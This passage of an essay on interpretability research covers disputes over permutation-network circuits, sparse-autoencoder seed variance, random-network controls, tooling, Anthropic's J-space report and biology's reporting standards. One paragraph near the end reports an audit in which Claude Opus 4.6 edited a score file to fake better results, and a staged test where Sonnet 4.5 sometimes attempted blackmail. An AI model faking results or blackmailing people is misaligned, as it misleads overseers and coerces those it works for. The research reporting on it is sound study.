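Conferences could run an easier version of this experiment. NeurIPS, which has already experimented with its own reviewing, could judge a random half of submissions only on correctness. Authors would already have finished their papers, so the result would show what reviewers select, not what researchers choose to work on. To affect that choice, a conference would have to announce the new criterion well in advance.

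NeurIPS recently made a small change to its rewards by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of its 2026 conference. Authors in the track will present alongside main-track authors in Sydney in December. Researchers could count replications of interpretability work before and after the change, but without random assignment they could not rule out other causes of any difference. The track accepted 16 papers, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), so any effect on interpretability will be hard to detect at first.

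## Experiments that apply several methods to the same network

Researchers can find out more directly why they disagree by keeping the network fixed and changing only the method, or only its random seed. The fullest example comes from a dispute about small networks that compose permutations. Two teams gave conflicting explanations of these networks, and a third team largely reconciled them.

### Two algorithms for combining permutations

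There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, each called a permutation. Carrying out permutation b and then permutation a gives another permutation, ab. The network takes a and b as input and must pick ab from the 120 possibilities. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and after enough training it makes almost no mistakes. The permutations form a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The hours on a clock face form another, since adding hours and wrapping round at 12 always gives an hour.

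Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns each permutation g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network does three things:

1. It looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c.

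The trace is largest when c = ab, because the two matrices then cancel out and leave the identity matrix.

The main network used two representations: "sign", which is a single number, 1 or −1, and "standard", which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Traces from these two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. The input weights lay almost entirely in the 17 of 120 dimensions that the two representations span. When the team deleted the standard version of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, the network's error rose from almost zero to well above that of random guessing. Deleting ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the same layer made no difference. The team found the same pattern in networks trained on seven different groups, although the representations varied between networks.

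Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this set-up exactly in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but concluded instead that the network tests many yes-or-no conditions, such as whether ab moves object 1 to position 5. The permutations that meet a given condition form a set called a coset.

Two neurons can test by addition whether ab moves object 1 to position 5. Suppose b moves object 1 to position k. Then ab moves it to position 5 only if a moves whatever is at k to 5. The first neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from b, depending on k. It receives one of the same five numbers with its sign reversed from a, depending on which position a moves to 5. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when ab moves object 1 to position 5. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The neuron outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect them. If either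 neuron fires, the network favours permutations that do not move object 1 to position 5. There are 25 such tests, and together their results identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For the vast majority of neurons, the contribution from each input barely varied within a coset. Deleting the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks and at 98 or 99 per cent in the other two. They also looked for the representation matrices and their products, and found only the single-number sign representation.

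They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. The output scores show why. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(g) is the number of objects that g leaves in place, minus 1, so the trace for a candidate c is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same position, minus 1. A network that counted those objects, without multiplying any matrices, would produce the same scores up to a constant.

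### How a third team combined the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same task and architecture and found a pattern that both teams had missed. In the standard representation, the five objects correspond to five evenly spaced vectors v₁ to v₅ in four-dimensional space, and every matrix ρ(g) simply swaps these vectors around. Each neuron in the trained network deals with one pair of vectors. Together the neurons give a candidate c the score

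score(c) = −Σ (vᵢ · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)vⱼ) × max(0, u·vᵢ − u·vⱼ)

where the sum covers all 25 pairs and u is a vector that the neurons share. If c is correct, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing. With vectors of length 1, the product in the first bracket is then 1 when i = j and −¼ otherwise. The pairs with i = j do not count, because the second factor is zero for them, so nothing lowers the score. If c is wrong, the matrix moves some vⱼ onto a different vᵢ. For at least some of these pairs the second factor is positive, and the score drops.

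Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input fit this pattern if and only if they come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Neither property implies the other. Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

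The new account also explains a puzzle from the first paper. Networks learn one representation of permutations far more often than another, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

To test how much each account explained, the team turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives the true accuracy, but an explanation should allow a faster check by identifying which pairs the network treats alike. Across 100 networks, trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average and confirmed an accuracy of 100 per cent. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the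 networks. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The matrix account yielded no useful guarantee either, since it does not specify how the neurons multiply.

A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues point out that they had to translate an informal explanation into a program, and their translation may have been too pessimistic. They also claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, they found specific departures from their own account, such as neurons that did not share the vector u.

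Wu and colleagues got their most worrying result by repeating the interventions that had convinced Stander and colleagues, this time on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use, so the coset algorithm cannot work there. The table gives the accuracy after each intervention.

| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
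|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace negative sums with their absolute value, not zero | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect goes in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had thought the absolute-value result especially informative because the intervention reduced the network's error, which the matrix account does not predict. But the intervention also reduced the error in the modulo-53 networks. A successful prediction about an intervention is weak evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predict the same result, though a failed prediction can still refute it.

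Later work complicates this control slightly. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks that add modulo a prime use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron treats as similar rather than identical. If that is right, the two kinds of network have more in common than was assumed in designing the control. McCracken and colleagues also treat the mechanisms in several rival accounts of modular addition as ways to carry out one algorithm. In one account, the network adds two angles on a circle, and in another it averages two points on the circle.

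*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves part of the agreement mathematically, for an idealised form of training and networks whose neurons square their input. It shows that, for any finite group, every neuron almost surely settles on a single representation, and that its weights take the simple form Wu and colleagues had observed. Not all later work reflects the reconciliation. Seven months after Wu and colleagues posted their paper, McCracken and colleagues still described Stander and colleagues as having refuted the claim that all these networks use the matrix algorithm.

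### One method, several answers

In the permutation dispute, different teams looked for different things. Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed that source of variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

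Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. An SAE feature has two lists of weights, one that detects it and one that adds its direction to the reconstruction. They did the pairing once with each list, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For a larger SAE, with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared 30 per cent.

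At least one of the features that appeared only once had a clear meaning. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. On average, though, features shared by more seeds were easier to interpret.

Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers could make SAEs much more consistent, and some of Paulo and Belrose's own comparisons support this. Overlap between SAEs rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew. At the same level of sparsity, SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation strength shared more of their features than those that fix the number of active features. Earlier studies had found that small SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90 per cent of their features. But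 researchers want more than consistency. Someone could raise it by using a smaller dictionary that misses many real features, or by giving every SAE the same seed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection, started from the same random seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers of a model. Paulo and Belrose think the group's success probably depended on the shared seed.

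The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that cannot be split further. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique called stitching, and found that the lists were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and found that features of a large SAE were often combinations of features from a smaller one. To take an invented example, a large dictionary might have an entry for "red square" where a small one has separate entries for "red" and "square". Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either find another way to identify basic units or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

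Some of these differences may be due to estimation error rather than non-identifiability. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the SAE's training objective, which has many local optima, settings that no small change can improve. If one of those settings is better than the rest, the objective has a single best answer and training has failed to find it. The effect of longer training suggests that this explains some of the differences. If the best runs are equally good and still disagree, the objective doesn't determine a single answer.

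### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also test interpretability methods on a network with random weights, which contains no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis did not correct for the large number of tests, so it identified brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

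The paper reports a similar experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether they were related to the review's sentiment. Several components of the activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. A random network still mixes its input words in a fixed way, so its activations presumably retain some information about whether a sentence contains "awful" or "superb".

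A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. An effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give is harder to rule out. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and checking whether the real result stands out from theirs. Twenty copies are enough for a significance level of 5 per cent, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1 in 21. In the paper's tests on probes, some findings disappeared and many effects shrank substantially.

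The paper supports its warning about SAEs by citing Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised language models. These features may well track real properties of the text, even though the model has learned nothing about those properties.

### Why one test can accept several explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Underspecification occurs when many explanations fit the same observations, and the main remedy is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed. Overdetermination occurs when a network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and the main remedy is to run more discriminating tests, usually targeted interventions.

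A network with two neurons illustrates overdetermination. Suppose both neurons copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if we switch off the second neuron, so the first alone seems to be the circuit. If we switch off the first instead, the second seems to be the circuit. Both circuits are perfectly accurate and as small as possible, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

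Swapping in activations from another run shows which explanation is right, which the earlier, weaker test could not do. When the input is 0, setting the second neuron to 1 changes the output to 1, which contradicts the claim that only the first neuron matters. The same test on the first neuron refutes the claim that only the second matters. The remaining explanation is that either neuron is enough.

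Better tests do not always decide between competing explanations, particularly if researchers allow any mapping between an algorithm and a network. Suppose a network outputs a × b × c, and a researcher tests the hypothesis that it first computes P = a × b, using a layer that only stores the three inputs. The network outputs 24 on the inputs 2, 3 and 4. In another run, on 5, 6 and 7, P would be 30. The researcher's mapping reads P by multiplying the first two stored numbers, and writes a new P by changing the second number to P divided by the first. Writing 30 into the first run changes the stored numbers to 2, 15 and 4, and the network outputs 120, as the hypothesis predicts (30 × 4 = 120).

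But the mapping, not the layer, did the multiplication. A similar mapping would give equally perfect support to the rival hypothesis that the network first computes b × c. Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness of causal abstraction and found that its methods can produce explanations even for random networks. Restricting the mapping to a rotation would prevent it from doing the multiplication, but that restriction is an assumption about how networks store information and needs its own defence.

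The strongest evidence of a real tie between incompatible explanations comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues. One team had full access to a small network and could search exhaustively. The team still found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal, and random networks had incompatible explanations too. The result covers only toy models and a particular set of criteria, and a richer set of interventions might eliminate some of these circuits, as it did in the two-neuron example.

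### What incentives could still explain

Paulo and Belrose changed only the random seed, and most of the features in their largest SAE changed. A desire for novelty or loyalty to a laboratory's tools cannot account for that, so incentives are not needed to explain why the same network yields different sets of features. Incentives could explain why readers seldom hear about these differences, since a researcher who trains only one SAE can publish its list of features without having to say which of nine lists to believe.

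*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a position paper at ICML 2026, finds that the vast majority of research on explaining genomic models uses a single method and reports only isolated successes. Most of these papers therefore could not have revealed disagreement between methods. The paper also tests several methods on models that predict where transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to DNA. The methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction. They also often missed DNA patterns that biologists already know to be important, and often failed to reflect how the model had reached its decision. When methods are unfaithful in this way, their disagreement may come from bad measurement rather than from several equally good explanations.

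Some evidence also suggests that researchers are willing to report problems with popular methods. Leask and colleagues published a negative result about SAEs at ICLR. The team included Neel Nanda, a prominent user of SAEs, and Lee Sharkey, whose work promotes an alternative. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda, whose paper they were criticising, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

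The permutation dispute is the best test of whether more work brings agreement, and for about half of the networks it did. The disagreement came largely from two incomplete descriptions of the same neurons, although it had looked like a contradiction about what the network computes. That is what one would expect if weak tests had been the problem. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since both teams carried out ablations and examined many networks. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that differences in methodology made the two accounts impossible to compare. But the task and architecture were the same, an auditor checking for good practice might well have approved both papers, and progress came from a new mathematical description and a harder test.

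Rewards for novelty may even have helped, because Stander's and Wu's teams each had a new algorithm to report alongside a check on earlier work, which probably made the checks easier to publish. Reconciliation still took 20 months from the first paper, even though the network had one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task. Three of the four members of Wu's team had no institutional affiliation, and the project relied partly on charitable grants, so ordinary academic careers did little to support it.

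For SAEs, researchers could test how much of the disagreement more work would remove, using fairly little compute. They could train many seeds for much longer than usual, keep the runs that reconstruct activations best at a given sparsity, and compare their features. If the best runs converge on the same features, the current variety is mostly a result of stopping training too early. If the features still differ between equally good runs, changing incentives won't produce a single list without a further criterion for choosing one.

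## Laboratory tools, closed models and self-published results

Interpretability researchers often start from software and trained components released by others, which make some units easier to study than others. Access also limits what they can study, because some of the field's best-known results concern models whose internals only the owners can inspect.

### How software reads and changes activations

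Standard neural-network software is suited to training models and normally discards the activations needed to reverse-engineer them. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda originally developed, accesses these activations through hooks, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. A hook is a small function that runs when the network reaches a chosen point and can save, delete or replace the activation there. For the swap test on 226 − 68, a researcher would use one hook to save activations from "21 + 17 =" and another to write them into the second run.

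The main libraries differ in which version of a model's code they run. TransformerLens rebuilds each model in its own code, so every part has the same name in every model, but someone has to add each new architecture by hand. NNsight runs the original code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It supports any model there and preserves its exact behaviour, but also its naming quirks. pyvene lets researchers describe an intervention and then carries it out. nnterp adds standard names and automatic checks to NNsight. This comparison comes from *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025). Dumas wrote that library and so has a reason to stress the drawbacks of the others.

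Different names for the same component can block a comparison between models. The sixth layer is `model.transformer.h[5]` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers[5]` in Llama, so a script written for one stops with an error on the other. This takes time to fix but misleads nobody, because the error makes the mismatch obvious.

A change in implementation can do more harm. One update to Hugging Face's software made the layers of Llama and Qwen models return their activations directly instead of inside a list. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. For example, a researcher's code might add a steering vector to the first item in a layer's output. Before the update, that item held the activations for every prompt in the batch, but now it holds only those for the first prompt. In a batch of 20 prompts, 19 would go unsteered, and the researcher might conclude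 that the direction has almost no effect.

Rebuilding a model carries a different risk, because a copy can produce the same outputs as the original with different internal values. If the original stores 2x and later multiplies it by 3, a copy could store x and multiply it by 6. Both produce 6x, but a rule that counts a neuron as active above some threshold could count it as active in the original and not in the copy.

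A library's defaults can also favour one unit of analysis. In 2025 nnterp gave standard access to the input and output of each MLP layer, but listed the activations inside the layer, which include the neurons, as future work. Users could still reach neurons through NNsight with more effort, but the layer's summed output was easier to get. Earlier circuit studies had used that output as their neuron baseline, a mistake that Arora and colleagues had to correct. Nothing links nnterp to those studies, but a researcher who used its easiest option as a neuron baseline would repeat the mistake.

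### Trained dictionaries and a shared platform

Anyone can download a library, but training a good set of dictionaries takes a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 adds autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, the original Gemma Scope paper describes the cost of such collections as a barrier outside large laboratories.

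A student with one graphics card can therefore study Gemma through DeepMind's features, but probably cannot train a comparable set of any other kind. Studies that use the collection can compare results feature by feature. But they also share the arbitrary choices made in training it, including the common random seed that Paulo and Belrose learned about, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the features belong to the model.

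Ease of access better explains which learned units researchers chose than why they preferred learned features to neurons. Someone who wants parameter components for a Gemma model, for example, may have to train them. Neurons come with every model, so ease of access does not explain the preference for learned features.

Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, makes such collections easier to use. Visitors can look up a feature, see text that activates it, and test what happens when they strengthen it. The site lists both Gemma Scope collections alongside individual neurons and models that OpenAI trained to have sparse weights. Having them in one place makes it easier to compare ontologies.

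Neuronpedia also spreads Anthropic's conventions. Researchers can upload attribution graphs to the site, as Goodfire and the non-profit EleutherAI have done, but the files must follow a format that Neuronpedia based on Anthropic's. The format suits explanations made of separate nodes and edges, so a helix would be harder to express in it.

### How attribution graphs left Anthropic

Anthropic first used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. In May 2025 it released code for generating the graphs on open models. Two members of its fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research built the interface. The release also depended on a competitor's work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that the graphs for Gemma used Gemma Scope transcoders.

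In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report, the "Circuits Research Landscape", which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. EleutherAI had written its own library for the method, and Goodfire had built a private version and used it to study how GPT-2 computes which of two numbers is greater. By then, visitors to Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs.

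The groups reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally made sense, though some pieces were missing or uninterpretable. The mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. These results are good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but only indirect evidence for the claims about Haiku, which none of the other groups could test.

The report also compares designs for the transcoders. Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, so this design needs 78 sets of output weights, while a simpler per-layer design needs 12. Training is demanding even for small models, since storing the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes.

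The contributors judged the designs by a "replacement score", the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input. The rest comes from error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but the design that needed less compute was not dramatically worse. A variant from earlier work by Gonçalo Paulo, one of the contributors, reproduced each layer's output more accurately but usually gave worse graphs.

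One score could also improve while another got worse. The contributors trained one set of transcoders further so that its predictions would match GPT-2's more closely. The gap between the transcoders' predictions and GPT-2's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, from 0.723 to 0.705. Reporting only the gap would have made the extra training look like an improvement.

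For addition, the graphs contained "lookup table features", each of which responds to particular combinations of inputs, rather than the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark had described. In their section of the joint report, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. Each graph also describes a single prompt, such as 57 + 39, while a helix appears only when researchers compare many numbers. Someone who used only attribution graphs would probably conclude that the model adds with a table. Here the tool does influence the ontology, although the contributors noticed the problem because another team had used a different method.

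### The J-space report

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* on its own site. The paper claims that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. The researchers call this set the J-space and compare it to the "global workspace" that one neuroscience theory uses to explain which thoughts are available to a person.

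They found it with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation h would alter the model's final activations at the same position and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and then scored every word in the model's vocabulary:

word scores = W × norm(Jh)

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next word, and norm is its usual rescaling step. The averaging matters most. Suppose that in three contexts a small push along one direction changes the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, while a push along another changes it by 1.5, −0.9 and −0.6. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so the lens keeps only the direction with a consistent effect.

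This gives one direction for each word. The J-space consists of all activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. The researchers call this limit "somewhat arbitrary", so the boundary of the J-space depends partly on their choice. They relate this new unit to an existing ontology by suggesting that the word directions are a subset of the model's features.

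In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing its "Soccer" direction with "Rugby" changed the answer to rugby. This is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions that influence what the model says. For a stricter test, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, which held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder, and gave both parts equal strength. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

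The results on reasoning are harder to explain by how the lens works. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the J-space but not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). However, *J-Space* points out that swapping one country for another gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

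### What outsiders could check

Anthropic released its code and many of its test prompts, and Neuronpedia published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. Anthropic did not release Claude's weights or the text it used to fit Claude's lenses. Outsiders can therefore replicate the experiments on other models but not on Claude.

Nanda had an advance draft and tried a replication with two junior researchers on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. His review, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic had asked him to write, calls the evidence for some such working memory compelling. His team's own results were mixed:

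- Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- Asking the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well.
- The tests on multilingual concepts and misspelt words succeeded.
- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

The tests of two-step facts were ambiguous. For "the capital city of the country that makes champagne", swapping "France" could change the answer either because the model uses France as an intermediate step to Paris or because the directions for France and Paris overlap. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, which supports the first explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and the paired concepts too closely related.

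He also thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may reflect his team's errors or a weaker model. This is reasonable, but it makes results on closed models hard to refute, because people can blame a failed replication on the substitute model, even though a successful one would support the original claim. A clear refutation would require access to Claude.

Nanda considers the J-space a useful approximation of the model's actual working memory, but one that will miss concepts with no single-token name. His team's most novel finding was that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences. He suspects that English-language models have similar concepts that the lens misses because no single token names them. If so, two models could work the same way and still seem to have different units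 because their vocabularies differ.

Other researchers have since taken up the method. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that in several open models the lens's directions have more consistent effects than random ones. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied the lens to a model that also processes images, and found that 100 prompts gave nearly the same picture of the layers as 1,000. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses concepts that span several tokens. These results are more informative about the lens than about the workspace, but they show that outsiders could build on the report within months. By November, Barez and colleagues had given the lens its own section in their survey.

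It helped that fitting a lens takes little compute. Nanda's team fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight graphics processors. Publicity may also have helped, but nobody has separated the two effects.

### Self-publication and commercial interest

A company that publishes on its own site decides what to release and when, and can share work that a journal would reject as too small. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat some results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Like the early forum culture, this informality removes some of the pressure to present every result as a major advance. Barez and colleagues colour their citations to show which work has passed formal peer review, but warn that unreviewed work is not necessarily worse.

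Outside researchers did scrutinize the J-space report. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that it was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Nanda likewise says that Anthropic ran extra experiments on the alternative explanation for two-step facts. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and no editor could reject the report or require changes. Anthropic also released a video on the same day as the report. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) connected the findings to the debate over machine consciousness, although the report takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

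Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it benefits if customers and regulators believe that it can monitor the model's reasoning. But it has also published findings that reflect badly on its products. In a pre-release audit, "manipulation" appeared in Claude Opus 4.6's J-space while the model edited a score file to fake better results. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail without intervention, but sometimes did when researchers suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Nanda finds the second result less convincing because the intervention may partly have stopped the model from saying those words, which would itself change its later actions.

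Goodfire's interest is more direct, because interpretability is its business and it gains if people believe networks are readable. Its 2026 studies of neurons reached that conclusion. However, its main evidence on language models came from open Qwen models, so critics such as inneratom-ai could apply the same measure to other open models and dispute what the measure meant. Access matters more than funding when judging a particular claim, because readers can discount a company's enthusiasm but have no substitute for missing weights.

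Commercial funding may still influence which questions researchers ask, though these cases can't show how much. It also paid for Gemma Scope, the graph library and the J-lens, which many academic groups now use but few could have afforded to develop.

### Whether tools create ontologies

In most of these cases the idea came before the tool. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because they already believed in superposition, and Anthropic built the J-lens to look for representations that a model could put into words. General libraries such as NNsight do not require any particular unit of analysis.

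Tools have more influence once a laboratory releases them. Gemma Scope's features became the ones outsiders had the resources to study, and the groups behind the joint report all worked with transcoders. This fits the coordination game, in which groups that share tools also share units. But the groups may have joined because they already liked transcoders, so the pattern does not prove that the tools came first.

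The resulting commitment seems fairly weak. Anthropic noted in its original papers that attribution graphs could use raw neurons, though the graphs would be somewhat less compact or readable. Curt Tigges, who helped write the joint report's comparison of transcoders, later led Goodfire's 2026 study in defence of neurons. Tools tied to particular laboratories therefore probably prolong differences between ontologies more often than they start them.

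A funder could test this by paying for neuron descriptions, dictionary features and parameter components for one new open model, and releasing them all through the same interface. If researchers still chose units according to their laboratory or their own training, convenience would not be the main cause. If their choices became much more mixed, their earlier preferences probably depended heavily on what was available.

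## Shared taxonomies and reporting standards in biology, psychology and interpretability

Even if researchers could reach every kind of unit through one interface, they would still need to know when two labels refer to the same thing. Biologists had this problem with genes in the 1990s and largely solved it by agreeing on a vocabulary. They found it harder to agree on what to report about an experiment. Psychologists have complained about muddled terms for over a century but still coin thousands of new terms.

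### Gene Ontology

In the late 1990s, biologists kept separate databases on the genes of yeast, fruit flies and mice. Each database used its own vocabulary, although species share many genes. Ashburner, Ball and colleagues (2000), in *Gene Ontology*, reported that biologists could infer the roles of about 12 per cent of a nematode worm's roughly 18,000 genes from similar genes in yeast. A computer could transfer such knowledge between species only if the databases described it in the same terms.

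The three databases therefore built a common vocabulary. The word "function" was particularly difficult. Biologists described the function of the protein tubulin either as "GTPase", a chemical activity, or as "constituent of the mitotic spindle", which refers to a structure in the cell. The consortium kept both meanings in separate lists of terms. One list covers the chemical activity of a gene's product, a second covers the larger process it contributes to, and a third covers where in the cell it acts. A gene can have terms from all three lists, and each annotation must cite its source and state the type of evidence.

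The Gene Ontology had about 4,500 terms in April 2000. By July 2025 it had 39,906, and curators had used them in over 1.1 million experimentally supported annotations from more than 185,000 papers (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025, *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

Most biologists never had to change how they wrote, because curators at the databases read their papers and assigned the terms. Cherry, Sherlock and Engel (2026), in *The Saccharomyces Genome Database*, describe the yeast database's curators as scientists with PhDs in permanent roles, many of whom stayed for ten years or more. The curators' careers presumably depended less on novelty than those of the researchers whose papers they read. Cherry and colleagues also stress trust, since the three databases agreed to build something that none of them could own. Two of the three authors helped to found the Gene Ontology,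 so this is a participants' account, but it fits the coordination game, in which groups gain by moving together.

The databases did not need to agree on everything first. *Ontologies for Bioinformatics* points out that they had begun with competing concepts of a gene. Researchers could still compare DNA and protein sequences to tell whether two entries concerned related genes, whatever each database called them. When biologists doubted that a stretch of yeast DNA was a gene, the yeast database kept the entry and labelled it "Dubious", which invited further experiments.

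Databases that agreed on terms could still apply them inconsistently, because each made its own annotations. *The Gene Ontology's Reference Genome Project* (2009) describes a later effort to make those annotations consistent. The consortium also keeps changing the vocabulary. In about three years it added 768 terms and removed 4,173, roughly a tenth of the total. Such changes can alter the results of analyses that use the terms, so Aleksander and colleagues ask users to cite the release they used.

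### MIAME and the journals

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Around 2000, most microarrays measured activity only relative to a reference sample, and laboratories used different reference samples. Researchers often posted results on their own websites without the information needed to judge how reliable the results were.

*Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues, 2001) lists six things a report of such an experiment should include: the experimental design, the array, the samples, the procedure for applying the samples to the array, the measurements, and the controls used to make results comparable. The list came from a grass-roots group that became the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society. MIAME left researchers free to choose their equipment, analysis and file format. Where no agreed vocabulary existed,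 they could define a term themselves and name a source for it, such as *Gray's Anatomy* for a cell type, so biologists could adopt the standard before they had agreed on their terms.

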